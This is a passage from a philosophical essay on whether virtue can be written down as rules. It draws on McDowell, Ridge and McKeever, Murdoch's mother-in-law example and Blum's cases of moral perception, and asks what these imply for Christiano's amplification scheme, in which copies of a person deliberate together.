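The test is also doubtful. When a rule and a person's reaction disagree, the rule may have failed to capture the person's view, the view may have shifted, or the reaction may be a mistake. McDowell sets aside cases where the view has shifted, though he admits in a note that there is no sharp line between discovering what your view requires and revising it. He does not consider here that the reaction might be mistaken. Goldberg's inconsistent clinicians show that reactions can be mistaken, so we cannot assume that the rule is always at fault.

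McDowell's best argument for the premise is in another note, where he says that any formula "will employ terms which themselves give rise to hard cases." In his sense, a hard case is one where people disagree about whether a concept applies and argument cannot settle the matter, so each ends up saying "But don't you see?" If every clause added to a code contains such terms, a longer code will resolve old hard cases but create new ones.

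Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, illustrates this with promises. Suppose the rule is that keeping a promise always counts in favour of an action. A promise made under threat is an exception, so we add "unless someone coerced it". But if I force you to promise not to harm innocent people, you should keep that promise, so the exception needs an exception. Promises to kill a friend's enemy or strangle a neighbour's cat are also exceptions. To avoid listing every immoral act, we could write "unless the content of the promise is immoral". This still misses a foolish promise that someone makes to himself, and a promise that the other person has asked him not to keep. We could write "unless there is a good explanation of why it doesn't count", but that is a rule of thumb, and people who reject exceptionless principles already accept those.

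Tsu concludes that a finite list of rules might exist but would probably be too long for a human mind, since every other rule would need its own exceptions. He may be too pessimistic about the number. Contract law has a fairly short list of reasons for not enforcing a promise, such as duress, fraud, illegality and release by the other party, and students learn it in a term. But courts still have to decide what counts as duress, and applying "immoral" in Tsu's version takes the same judgement that the code was supposed to replace. So the example supports McDowell's point about terms, at least for codes that use moral words.

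In a later paper that Tsu quotes, McDowell questioned whether the code could be written without moral words, using only plain descriptions of who did what and who was hurt. He argued that however long a list we make of the things a moral word applies to, there may be no way to group just those things together in non-moral terms. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of moral concepts. Tsu's examples include pain, which usually matters morally but matters little when a nurse draws blood, and lying, which is unobjectionable in a card game that depends on bluffing.

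The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two versions of this claim. The weaker version is that the meaning of a moral word does not include any non-moral pattern. This is plausible, but it allows that someone who knew all the cases could discover a pattern in them, much as chemists discovered what samples of water have in common. The stronger version is that there is no pattern to discover. Ridge and McKeever think that reflection on moral words is not enough to establish this, and McDowell says only that there "may" be no pattern. Tsu's card game doesn't settle the question, because the exception "unless the players have agreed to a game that permits it" is stated in non-moral terms.

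Another of Tsu's cases seems an even weaker argument against codes. A man promises his girlfriend that he will wear yellow shoelaces on their date, so the colour of his shoelaces, normally trivial, becomes morally important. No code would mention shoelaces, but "keep your promises" covers the case once we add that he promised. Tsu replies that a man who sincerely accepts the rule might come home exhausted and fail to notice what colour his laces are. That is true, but the rule is still complete. The case shows that having a rule does not guarantee noticing when it applies, which is a more modest conclusion than uncodifiability but may matter more to anyone who plans to give written principles to many helpers.

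### The case for a finite pattern

In *Principled Ethics*, Ridge and McKeever (2006) argue that practical wisdom depends on principles. They accept that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. The fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but not if it would also humiliate someone. They call facts that cancel a reason "defeaters" and background conditions that a reason needs "enablers". A practically wise person can judge well in a full range of new situations. Ridge and McKeever argue that a limited human mind could not do this if the facts that could matter, and the ways in which other facts could cancel them, were infinite or unmanageably many. They conclude that there must be a manageable number of them, working in regular ways, so somebody could in principle state them.

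Tsu also discusses a similar argument about moral words by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith. People learn to use "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. The three philosophers think this would be impossible unless the examples had something in common for the learner to pick up.

In reply, McDowell agrees that the teaching is sparse. The teacher shows the pupil what to do in a few cases and says something about why, and the pupil then goes on correctly to new ones. But working out a universal formula from so little would be even more remarkable, he argues, since it would require a lucky guess. He prefers to say that, given a common human nature and a shared way of life, this sort of teaching simply makes people sensitive to new kinds of similarity. The reply counts against the view that pupils guess a formula, but it does not show that there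 is no pattern, because people can respond to patterns they have never formulated. As the encyclopedia entry points out, a native speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if rules govern grammar.

Tsu replies to Ridge and McKeever that a wise person never has to deal with all the potentially relevant facts at once. Only a few matter in any particular situation, and the person needs to be sensitive only to those. An art critic judges paintings the same way, although there is no limit to the features that could make a painting good. This explains how a person can cope on each occasion, but it doesn't answer Ridge and McKeever's question of how the same person comes to be sensitive to the right few facts on occasions unlike any before.

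Other critics deny that anyone is as wise as the argument requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Schroeder's view that a more modest kind of practical wisdom doesn't need principles without exceptions, and Leibowitz's view that moral skill can be broad and still fail in entirely new circumstances. *Should Generalism Be Our Regulative Ideal?*, a 2015 reply to Ridge and McKeever, likewise argues that Ridge and McKeever's assumptions are too controversial.

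This seems to be the best answer to Ridge and McKeever, but if wisdom comes from a sensitivity that follows no pattern, there is less reason to trust it on questions far from the cases that formed it. If the wise person would judge well on entirely new questions, that is evidence for a pattern, though perhaps not one anybody could state. Supporters of amplification want Hugh to answer new questions, such as how to govern machines more capable than people, so they have some reason to hope Ridge and McKeever are right.

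### Adding 2

McDowell expects readers to resist the claim that virtue cannot be written down as rules, because of what he calls a prejudice about rationality. They assume that a person who judges consistently must be following some universal principle, known or unknown, and that without one the judgements would only be a series of reactions. He attacks this assumption with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

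When a teacher tells a pupil to add 2 and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, his answers don't establish that understanding the instruction has put a mechanism in his mind that will keep producing the right numbers unless it breaks down. He has written only part of an endless series, and after 1000 he could write 1004, 1008, 1012 and insist that he is doing the same as before. Neither his earlier answers nor his saying "I'm adding 2 each time" rules this out. Our evidence for the mechanism is the same as our evidence that he will write 1002 next, so supposing that the mechanism exists gives us no further reason to expect 1002.

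McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that a pupil told to keep adding 2 will not write 1004 after 1000, but that we misunderstand what this confidence rests on, which is people's shared sense of what is similar to what. He quotes the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who found this thought simple, difficult and terrifying. McDowell compares the feeling to vertigo. He thinks people feel it when they try to look at their practices from outside, and that the cure is to stop trying. If even arithmetic depends on shared human responses, the fact that moral judgement depends on them more obviously is no objection to it.

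The standard objection is that McDowell's argument proves too much. Wittgenstein's point about following rules applies even to adding 2, which is as codifiable as anything could be. The argument would therefore apply to every concept and reveal nothing special about ethics. Ridge and McKeever make this objection in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and add that Kantians would have no reason to worry if Kant's principle turned out to have the same status as a basic rule of logic.

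The objection would be decisive if McDowell had inferred from the example that virtue is uncodifiable, but he did not. He says we can still explain a step in a number series as a deduction from the rule and the last number reached. In a note he adds that mathematics has no hard cases and calls this a significant fact about mathematics. He uses the example to show that a formula is not what makes a practice rational, so moral judgement is not irrational for lacking one. The example shows this reasonably well, but it is no evidence that ethics lacks a formula, a claim that rests entirely on the cases in which codes go wrong.

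Wallace thinks that McDowell has confused the search for principles with the search for an argument that would force a person with no moral concern to acquire it. Giving up on such an argument removes only one motive for believing in principles. T. M. Scanlon's theory, for example, explains moral reasoning by the wish to justify our actions to others on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon means this as an account of what moral people already care about, so it would lose nothing if morality could not be justified from outside. To reject it, Wallace says, McDowell would have to find fault with its details.

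The comparison with arithmetic raises another difficulty. Everyone else agrees that the person who writes 1004 has gone wrong. In ethics, two people who learned fairness from the same parents can disagree about whether a daughter who gave up work to nurse her father should inherit more than her brother, and both can sincerely claim to be applying the idea as they always have. McDowell concedes that we share our responses only partly in such cases. He insists that one of the two may still be right, and perhaps one is. But if shared responses are what justify our confidence that we are going on in the same way, that confidence is less justified where people don't share them.

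### What stands out

McDowell still has to explain what guides a virtuous person, if principles do not. His example is someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Part of the explanation is that the person cares about friends and noticed that this friend was unhappy and open to comfort. But the same explanation would fit someone who went to the friend while believing it was the wrong thing to do, perhaps because she had promised to look after her sister's children. A full explanation has to include why the virtuous person acted on this concern rather than her others.

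McDowell says this depends on the person's whole conception of how to live. If that conception were a ranking of concerns, with friends above parties and promises above friends, we could look up the answer. Since he thinks no one can draw up such a ranking in advance of everything that might happen, the conception has to appear instead in which fact the person sees as the one to act on. He calls this the perception of saliences, taking the word "salient" from David Wiggins.

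McDowell explains a virtuous action in two stages. First, the person's conception of how to live makes one fact about the situation stand out from all those that could have been reasons for a good person to act. Second, that fact and the matching concern lead the person to act. The other facts still affect the result. For example, whether courage requires someone to enter a burning house depends on how bad the fire is and who is inside. Once courage does require it, McDowell thinks, the danger no longer counts for the brave person as a reason to stay out.

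McDowell says that it can take effort to see what is salient in a situation, and that one person can help another to see it by describing the situation skilfully or by discussing the point of a concept such as loyalty. Such arguments never compel agreement as a proof does, but he still regards them as appeals to reason.

The account describes ordinary moral life convincingly, but it doesn't explain much. We explain a person's choice by what stood out to them, and what stood out by their conception of how to live, but we can't understand that conception apart from such choices. McDowell accepts this because he thinks we can understand a virtuous person's outlook only from within, or from a similar enough outlook. The account doesn't help people decide what to do or whom to trust unless they already share the outlook.

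Wallace tries to make McDowell's view more definite. He imagines a driver who stops on the way home from work to help a stranger push a car out of a snowbank. If the driver had been taking a badly injured friend to hospital, the same act would have been wrong. On one reading of McDowell, the driver simply sees which act is right in each case and can say nothing more about it. Wallace thinks this is too little, because we expect a sensible driver to be able to explain the difference. On the reading he prefers, the virtuous person is like a connoisseur of wine, who has no general formula for a good wine but can always say what is good about a particular one.

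Wallace points out two weaknesses in the comparison. We believe wine experts are judging something real only because they largely agree, but people who seem equally decent disagree about a great deal, such as how much to give to charity. McDowell could limit the account to smaller communities that do agree, but then each community's virtue would look like a specialised taste, with no more claim on outsiders than a liking for claret. Wallace thinks general principles are still attractive because they give people who disagree a common framework for arguing. Copies of one person would meet the condition of agreement too easily, since they would also share that person's prejudices.

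### Rules that need a trained eye

Several philosophers have proposed rules that leave room for judgement and so avoid most of McDowell's argument. Barbara Herman, a Kantian, thinks that people notice moral features of situations through what she calls rules of moral salience. These pick out things like lying, stealing and the need for help as matters that require thought, without settling what to do about them. Tsu reports that she keeps the rules simple by leaving out their exceptions, because a rule that listed every exception could not guide anybody. Tsu objects that rules with exceptions only summarise what people already see and may make them see a problem where there is none. Such false alarms seem a minor problem, since an unnecessary second look at a harmless lie does little damage. Herman's rules are closer to a checklist than a code, which makes them easy to give to someone else.

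Tsu has both attacked and defended rules. In a chapter of Birondo and Braun's collection *Virtue's Reasons* (2017), he distinguishes four views of how rules and virtue work together in a virtuous person's reasoning. He argues that virtue is uncodifiable only on McDowell's conception of it, and that there is a good initial case for preferring what he calls the pro tanto conception. A pro tanto rule identifies something that always counts for or against an action but that other considerations can outweigh. For example, "Keep your promises" would mean that having promised to do something is always a reason to do it, but sometimes not a sufficient one.

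This changes what counts as a counterexample. If a woman breaks a promise to meet her brother for lunch because she has to take an injured stranger to hospital, the rule about promises remains true. Her promise counted, but the stranger's need counted for more, and she probably owes her brother an apology. McDowell's cases, in which a code gives the wrong answer, are not counterexamples to such rules, because the rules do not give final answers. Tsu's example of the promise to strangle a cat is more of a problem for these rules, since it is hard to believe that such a promise counts even slightly in favour of the killing. A defender could say that it does count but is overwhelmingly outweighed, though few people would find that natural. When two rules conflict, somebody still has to judge which consideration is weightier.

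Medical ethics has the same difficulty. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built an influential approach on general principles that can give way to one another, and many writers have tried to make the principles more definite by specifying what they require in narrower kinds of case. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, examines what the uncodifiability thesis implies for this approach. Specification can help, since a hospital that has worked out what respecting an unconscious patient's wishes requires does not need to start again each time. But writing the narrower rule takes judgement, and the next unusual patient may call for more.

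The virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse accepts the uncodifiability thesis in one form but denies that it leaves virtue ethics without rules. Every virtue supplies an instruction and every vice a prohibition, so people can follow rules such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is cruel". *Virtue Ethics*, her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with Glen Pettigrove, describes the kind of moral code that she and others rejected. That code was supposed to settle what to do in any case, and to do so in terms that a person without virtue could understand and apply correctly. The second requirement matters most because it would allow a clever and heartless person, or one of Aristotle's gifted young mathematicians, to get every answer right.

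Hursthouse's rules do not answer McDowell's argument. Suppose a manager writes a reference for a former employee and leaves out that he was often late during his wife's illness. Someone has to see whether the omission is dishonest or merely decent, and a person with poor judgement will get it wrong while sincerely trying to follow the rule against dishonesty. Wallace said the same of Kantian principles that require people to be kind or helpful. Such rules are still useful, though critics of virtue ethics sometimes conclude that they are empty. A manager who had been thinking only about whether the reference would succeed will stop when she thinks of the word "dishonest", and she will know what to look for in what she has written. Her colleagues will also have something definite to argue with her about.

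It is therefore true that applying these rules already requires trained moral perception, but this is an objection only if the rules are meant for people who lack it. In Christiano's scheme they would be meant for copies, and a copy who read "do what is kind" would understand it as its author did. McDowell's argument doesn't rule out such instructions, because it concerns rules that someone applies mechanically. His account of salience is a greater obstacle. On that account, a person picks out the fact to act on by taking in all the facts that could have mattered, and each helper would have only some of them.

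## Murdoch on attention

McDowell starts with a person who already sees what situations require. Iris Murdoch (1919–1999), a novelist and philosopher whose work influenced his, was more interested in how people who see badly come to see better. She thought they improve through attention, which she described as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Attention is slow work, and much of it happens when there is no decision to make. She developed the idea in three essays from the 1960s, collected in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970).

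### The mother-in-law

"The Idea of Perfection", the first of the essays, contains the example that most later writers on Murdoch discuss. A mother, M, feels hostile towards her son's wife, D. In the passage that Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* reprints, M thinks D good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and "always tiresomely juvenile". She dislikes D's accent and the way she dresses, and thinks her son has married beneath him. But M, a very correct person, behaves beautifully to D throughout and never lets her opinion show. Murdoch then supposes that the couple have emigrated, or that D has died, so that M has no further chance to treat her well or badly.

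M could live with her grievance for the rest of her life. But she is intelligent and capable of self-criticism. She admits that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. As she reflects on the D she remembers, she gradually comes to see her as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, spontaneous rather than undignified, and delightfully youthful rather than tiresomely childish. Nobody has told M anything new about D, and M's behaviour has been faultless throughout.

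Murdoch aimed the example at a picture of morality common in Oxford in the 1950s. Lawrence Blum's *Iris Murdoch*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out its main assumptions. On this picture, everyone lives in the same world of facts and brings their own values to it, and what matters morally is what they then choose to do. Private reflection counts only if it leads to a decision. So M has done nothing, since she behaved just as well when she despised D as she did afterwards. Murdoch thinks M has plainly been doing something, and that what she did was moral.

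Murdoch removes D from the example, which makes action impossible, so a critic could fairly say that it shows only that thoughts matter when nobody can act on them. But the ordinary case, in which D comes to lunch every Sunday, seems to help Murdoch more than the critic. M's manners would be the same in both years, but her jokes, her silences and what she said about D to her sister would change. D would probably notice the difference without being able to point to anything M had done wrong before.

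### Seeing before choosing

Murdoch concludes from M's change of mind that "I can only choose within the world I can see." Suppose M has to decide whether to invite D for Christmas. While she finds D tiresome, she can invite her out of duty or find an excuse. Once she sees D as youthful and spontaneous, she may want her there and hardly have to decide. Murdoch thinks a person who sees a situation clearly often has little left to decide, because most of the choosing is already done.

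If so, moral life goes on all the time. What people habitually attend to gradually builds up the world in which they later have to act, and Murdoch thinks that acting well depends partly, perhaps largely, on those habits. She includes a person's conversation, silences, opinions of others and sense of humour in what she calls a continuous fabric of being. Someone who laughs when a friend mocks a disabled man has not made a decision, but the laugh is as much a part of their character as their decisions are.

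Murdoch also distinguishes two senses of knowing what a word means. In the ordinary sense, M already knew the words "rude" and "spontaneous" and used them as other people do. In a deeper sense, her grasp of them has changed, and this change depends on her own history, including her jealousy of D and her effort to get over it. Murdoch remarks that people have a different idea of courage at forty from the one they had at twenty. People can't get this second kind of knowledge from a dictionary. She holds that we can aim at a perfect understanding of a word, or of another person, but never reach it, which explains the essay's title.

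### What she took from Simone Weil

Murdoch borrowed the word "attention" from Simone Weil (1909–1943), a French philosopher and political activist who became a kind of Christian mystic in her last years. Murdoch discovered Weil's writings in the early 1950s and reviewed her *Notebooks* in 1956. She never hid the debt, although British philosophers hardly knew Weil's work. In a letter from a collection introduced in the Iris Murdoch Review (2018), she says that her novel *The Unicorn* is full of Weil, though apparently few readers can spot "the greater source of my 'wisdom'".

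For Weil, the highest object of attention is God, and attending means emptying oneself and waiting for the truth to arrive. She thought a schoolchild who struggles with a geometry problem is training the same capacity, even if she never solves it. Weil calls attention "the rarest and purest form of generosity" (quoted in The Southern Cross, 2026). Murdoch kept the idea that the self has to get out of the way, which she called unselfing, but replaced Weil's God with something similar, the Good. According to Blum, she also made attention more active than Weil had. M sets out to find a better view of D instead of waiting for one to come to her. Blum notes that Niklas Forsberg thinks Murdoch stayed closer to Weil on this point than most readers suppose.

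The obstacle to attention is the self, so M's trouble was never a lack of information. Christopher Cordner, another of Murdoch's interpreters, points out that loving attention doesn't provide more details about someone, such as that she likes chocolate or is afraid of snakes. Being perceptive isn't enough either. Julius King, a character in Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat*, reads other people's vanity very well but uses what he sees to harm them, so Aristotle would have called him clever but not wise.

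### McDowell's expert and Murdoch's learner

Readers often group McDowell with Murdoch because he drew on her work, but their accounts differ in ways that matter for amplification. McDowell's kind person is reliable, whereas Murdoch's M was wrong for years about someone she saw regularly, and corrected her view by working on herself.

McDowell's kind person and M also differ in what they see, since the kind person sees a requirement to act, while M comes to see what D is like, and no particular action follows. Setiya (2013), in *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good*, agrees with McDowell that someone who sees a situation fully will have a motive to act well, but denies that what she sees must be a requirement. He also answers the old objection that a person can apply a moral word correctly and still not care. Using Murdoch's two senses of knowing a word, he replies that such a person knows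 it only in the ordinary sense. This answer is as hard to test as McDowell's reply about clouded vision, but it is easier to believe of M, because Murdoch describes what it was like for her to know the words without yet understanding them.

On McDowell's account, someone who wanted to copy a wise person would look for one whose perception was already sound, and each copy would then only need to see enough of the case. On Murdoch's account, even the best candidate is still learning to see particular people, and a copy would preserve her at whatever stage she had reached. M has the same upbringing and much the same experience a week before she begins to doubt herself as she does a year later, but a copy made at the earlier point would share her snobbery.

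Murdoch admits that some people are good without this struggle, and she wanted a philosophy that could do justice to "both Socrates and the virtuous peasant". Her examples include a simple, inarticulate, unselfish mother of a large family. But she denies that this woman "illuminates" goodness, which Jamieson, in *Are some mothers compulsively good?*, finds perplexing. Jamieson considers whether the mother's goodness may carry over less well to people outside her household, because her role makes her attend to each member of it, whereas nothing obliged M to think again about D. This mother would be useless in Christiano's tree. Its members communicate in writing, so whoever chose Hugh would have to pass over people who are good mostly in what they do for those around them and cannot explain their goodness.

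### Two passengers on a subway

Blum had described a simpler failure of perception in *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991). John and Joan are sitting in a subway carriage with no empty seats. A woman in her thirties is standing near them with two fairly full shopping bags. John notices only that she is holding some bags, while Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. John's eyesight is as good as Joan's, and he may be just as willing to help. If somebody said "she looks tired", he would perhaps agree and stand up. But until then he can't apply his belief that one should help people in discomfort, because he hasn't noticed any.

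Another of Blum's cases is closer to M's. Tim, who is white, is waiting for a taxi near a black woman and her daughter. A driver goes past them and stops for him, and Tim gets in, relieved. He realises only later, if he thinks about it, that the driver may have passed them over because of their race. He had seen everything he needed to recognise this at the time, but his relief kept him from doing so.

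In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Blum identifies three points in Murdoch's work where attention can fail. A person may, like John, not notice that anything calls for attention. She may try to think about someone else and find herself thinking about her own resentment instead. Or she may focus on the other person but still not see them justly, because old fantasies get in the way. M escapes the first failure when she starts to doubt herself, and the rest of her story is about the other two.

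Wright uses research on expert performers to argue that perception of this kind is central to mature moral agency, though she accepts that it has limits. The comparison with experts suits Joan better than M. People practise noticing discomfort daily and get some feedback, as when a stranger gratefully accepts a seat. They get much less practice at judging a daughter-in-law, since most have only one or two in a lifetime.

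### What a copy could see

Murdoch died long before anyone proposed amplification, and Blum's examples don't concern it, so the following argument extends their cases to a new subject. A tree of deliberators receives its question in words, so someone must first have noticed something and found a way to express it.

In John's case the tree never starts. Even unlimited copies of himself would not help the woman with the bags, because it would not occur to him to ask about her. They would answer only what he did ask, such as which stop he should change at. A defender could reply that the question need not depend on John noticing her. Christiano's early version simply asks what the machine should do, and someone could attach a film of the carriage. That is an improvement, but the first helper to watch the film is a copy of John and is liable to overlook her too.

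A standing list of questions might do more for him. If a copy of John has to answer "does anyone here need a seat?", he will probably look at the woman and say yes, since his failure was in noticing, not in judgement. Herman's rules of moral salience work in much this way, and they would give John part of what Joan has and he lacks. But they only help with failures that somebody has foreseen, and nobody would have thought to list the question of whether M's dislike of an accent was jealousy.

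If M asks copies of herself whether D is vulgar, they inherit her word. Whether they answer yes, no or somewhat, they treat vulgarity as the thing to find out about. Splitting the question makes this worse. One copy considers D's accent, another her clothes and a third her table manners, and each gives a fair answer by the standards of M's circle. M then learns that D is moderately vulgar, which may even be true in the ordinary sense of the word, but she is no nearer to seeing D as anything else. A tree of copies is very well suited to specifying the facts, but Murdoch wrote in a 1956 essay, "Vision and Choice in Morality", that people sometimes need a fresh vision and not another attempt to specify them.

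However, a copy need not accept the question as M put it. A copy of M has her capacity for self-criticism as well as her snobbery, and it knows about her jealousy, which her friends may not. It could write back that "vulgar" is an unfair word and that she should look again. Murdoch doesn't say what first prompted M to doubt herself, and a message like this seems as likely a cause as any. But copies might not send one often, since M herself went a long time without looking again.

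If only one of the fifty copies objects to the word "vulgar", the effect of its objection depends on how M combines the replies. Averaging them would treat the objection as random error. To act on it, M would have to recognise that this reply was better than the other forty-nine, even though she herself had thought "vulgar" was the right word. Christiano's scheme leaves her free to do this, unlike an automatic rule for combining answers.

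What the copy could see in D beyond M's description depends on whether it remembers D. A copy made after M came to know D would have all of M's memories. D has gone away, so M has only her memories too, and she still changes her mind. A copy could in principle do the same. The main obstacle is then time. Murdoch says only that M's view changes over a period, but it is hard to imagine it taking an hour. A copy that spent its hour beginning to doubt its picture of D would then stop, and the next copy would begin with the old picture and a note from the last one. M could read a hundred such notes without her picture changing, though whether one person can convey to another in words what she has come to see is a large question.

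Most questions put to a tree would be about people the copies had never met. In "The Idea of Perfection", Murdoch thinks people help each other to see by talking about something that is in front of both of them. An art critic, for example, can help us if we are looking at the same picture and know something of the concepts he uses. Copies of M understand each other's concepts better than any two people ever have, because they share the private history that gave her words their meaning for her. But D is not in front of them, and they have only M's account of her.

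Much then depends on how M writes. "D is pert and familiar" gives a copy M's verdict without the behavior behind it. If M writes that D came in by the kitchen door, kissed her and asked what was for lunch, the copy may think that D sounds affectionate. A description can contain more than its writer saw in it. Charles Arrowby, the narrator of Murdoch's novel *The Sea, the Sea*, is sure that a woman he loved in his youth is longing for him to rescue her from her husband. Readers have only his account, but they can tell from it that he is wrong well before he realizes it.

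But readers of a novel have several hundred pages to go on. Martha Nussbaum, in *Iris Murdoch* (The New Republic), thinks a writer needs long and detailed narrative to show inner moral effort at all. That is a problem for any version of the tree that limits how much a node may read. M would also choose what to include. She might remember the kitchen door and forget that D once sat up with her when she was ill. A copy could partly get round this by asking M whether D had ever been kind to her. M would then remember that night, and might not need the rest of the tree.

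### Whether M is deceiving herself

M's new opinion of D is convenient. M misses her son, resentment is unpleasant, and it feels good to think one has risen above it. She may have swapped an unkind fantasy for a kind one. Murdoch accepts that some people would call M deluded. She says that M's new view need not be accurate and asks readers to imagine a case in which it is. This is enough for her argument that inner effort can be moral activity, but it leaves open how M, or anyone else, could tell an accurate new view from a deluded one.

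Murdoch at least takes the danger of distorted vision seriously. She accepted much of Freud's account of the mind and thought that where the self is concerned "fantasy is a stronger force than reason". She was also suspicious of comforting ideas in philosophy. *Iris Murdoch on God and Good* (Gomes 2026) notes her warning, in the second essay of *The Sovereignty of Good*, that the search for unity is deeply natural and may produce nothing but illusions. Her remedy for a distorted view is to keep looking, which means using the suspect faculty to check itself.

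Murdoch asked for a just gaze as well as a loving one, and nothing in her account prevents a just look from lowering M's opinion. Her example can obscure this because M moves from a harsh opinion to a kind one, which makes attention look like a habit of thinking well of people. Susan Wolf argues that we can direct loving attention at someone whose faults we see completely. A mother charmed by her daughter's new husband might look again at the way he answers for his wife at dinner, and be right to like him less. If Murdoch had told that story instead, we would not suspect the mother of being sentimental, though she might still be jealous and mistaken.

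A harder problem is that nothing checks private attention. Kahneman and Klein found that people learn to see well when they get feedback on their mistakes, and M can't get any once D has left. Murdoch can reply that M's conclusions are still open to dispute, because "spontaneous" is a public word and anyone who knew D can challenge it by describing an occasion when D's charm was carefully planned. In the example, though, M tells nobody what she thinks.

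Murdoch later came to think that attention needed support. In *Metaphysics as a Guide to Morals* (1992) she kept attention at the centre but added duties, such as not lying, which bind people even when they see badly. She also added "axioms", fixed political standards such as the rights of women. Duties are the easiest part of morality to send through a tree, since "don't lie" means much the same to a helper with ten minutes as to one with ten years. But Murdoch thought that a merely dutiful man may be "content with too little", and M, who did her duty by D for years while despising her, illustrates this.

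### What other people see

Other people often correct our view of someone faster than we can. M might have changed her mind in an afternoon if one of D's friends had described how nervous D was before every visit. Several critics think Murdoch neglected this. Nussbaum writes that she shows almost no interest in the social and political sources of a person's moral vision. Alasdair MacIntyre, reviewing *Metaphysics as a Guide to Morals*, objected that it lacked any idea that people achieve the good together. Blum adds that M's snobbery is a class prejudice absorbed from the people around her. People pick up stereotypes of race, class or age without choosing to, and often without knowing it, and these affect how they see strangers as well as relatives. Murdoch had little to say about such distortions because she traced bad vision mainly to the individual ego and thought that people form their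 vision mainly by their own efforts of attention.

M also never asks D anything, even while D is still nearby. Weil thought that love of one's neighbour comes down to being able to ask "What are you going through?" Murdoch's agent mostly looks, and in 1992 Murdoch was still defending this distance against the theologian Martin Buber's view that moral life consists in meeting other people and responding to them. This seems a real gap in the example, because M corrects her opinion of D without D having any say in it.

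Murdoch's recent interpreters think her account has room for such correction. Bridget Clarke argues that attention can include criticism of one's own outlook, including what one has absorbed from one's society. M does some of this when she admits that she may be snobbish. *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought* goes further and treats her ethics as an answer to the political question of how citizens of a free society keep their self-concern in check when nobody forces them to. These replies show that Murdoch can welcome help from other people, but not that M would have noticed her prejudice if everyone she knew had shared it.

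Copies of M are a poor source of this kind of help, because they grew up where she did and find the same accents common. Christiano's idea doesn't require all the deliberators to be copies of one person, so the designers could include D's sister, or D herself. Either of them would see things in M's description that M's copies would miss. But she would lack M's private understanding of the words M used, so M would have to explain what she meant by "familiar" to someone who had always thought it was a compliment.

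## Whether a machine can have a skill that no stated rules capture

The nodes of any tree that engineers could build would be machine-learning models trained to answer as people do, not copies of a person. A perfect copy of a wise person has that person's moral perception by definition, but a trained model may not. Some writers on machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that make moral decisions, have concluded that no machine can have a skill that nobody can write down, but they treat several different claims as one.

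### Four claims about uncodifiable skills

People who call a skill uncodifiable may mean any of the following:

1. Nobody can state rules that give the skilled person's answers when someone applies them mechanically.
2. Nobody can put the results of the skill into words.
3. No algorithm could produce the skilled person's answers.
4. Nobody can divide the work among people who each do a part.

McDowell argued only that nobody can state the rules. You can pick out your sister on a crowded station platform, but you could not give a stranger rules for doing it reliably. You can still easily state the result by pointing and saying "that's her". A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it runs an algorithm for much the same task.

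Some questions have no algorithm even though they are precise and each answer is a single word. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every possible computer program, whether that program will ever stop. The taste of a stew is the opposite case. A cook with no talent can make the stew by following an exact recipe, but you couldn't learn how it tastes from any description if you had never eaten anything like it.

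Whether work can be divided is a separate question from whether rules can capture the skill it takes. A radiologist who reads the scan and a physician who examines the patient can reach a diagnosis together, though neither could write down how they do their part. The rule for finding a contradiction in a novel is simple to state, but readers who each have one chapter will miss a contradiction between chapters 2 and 30.

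Rules that someone could apply mechanically would be an algorithm, so if no algorithm could have a skill, nobody could state such rules for it. The reverse does not follow. As the phone shows, an algorithm can have a skill even if nobody can state rules for it. The word "mechanically" makes this easy to miss because it can also mean crudely, as when a clerk refuses a refund to a customer who is one day late because she was in hospital. A process that a machine carries out need not be crude in that way. Chappell (2005), in *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Jonathan Dancy's book of the same name, complains that writers often present the rejection of "mechanical" moral decisions as a special discovery of particularists. Defenders of principles reject them too.

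Knowledge that needs no principles is also different from knowledge that no principles could express. In *Perception and the myth of the moral given*, Smith (2011) accepts that we may see that someone is cruel as directly as we see a tree. But Smith finds it hard to understand how people could share such knowledge, for instance by passing it on to children, if nobody could put it into principles at all. One answer is that children learn it from examples, though philosophers disagree about what that requires.

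### Whether there must be a pattern to learn

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that nobody could learn a moral word from examples with nothing in common. They begin with the way ordinary facts change our moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. We then learn that he had to break it to save a life, and decide it was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we go back to thinking it was wrong.

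The non-moral facts about an act seem to settle whether it is right. If two acts were exactly alike in every non-moral respect, one could not be right and the other wrong. So a complete list of non-moral descriptions of every possible right act would determine which acts are right. Philosophers still dispute whether the acts on that list have anything in common apart from being right.

If the acts people call wrong had nothing in common, learning the word from examples would be like trying to predict the next entry in a table of random numbers from the first hundred. Children do learn to use "wrong" much as other people do, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that there is a pattern. They are willing to accept that the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another, and their argument is compatible with people responding to the pattern without being able to state it.

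They have a second argument, which *Shapelessness and predication* examines. Words apply to things because of how those things are. If right acts had no non-moral feature in common, "right" would seem to apply to them for no reason. The paper finds this argument less compelling than it first appears, but does not claim to prove that right acts lack a common non-moral feature.

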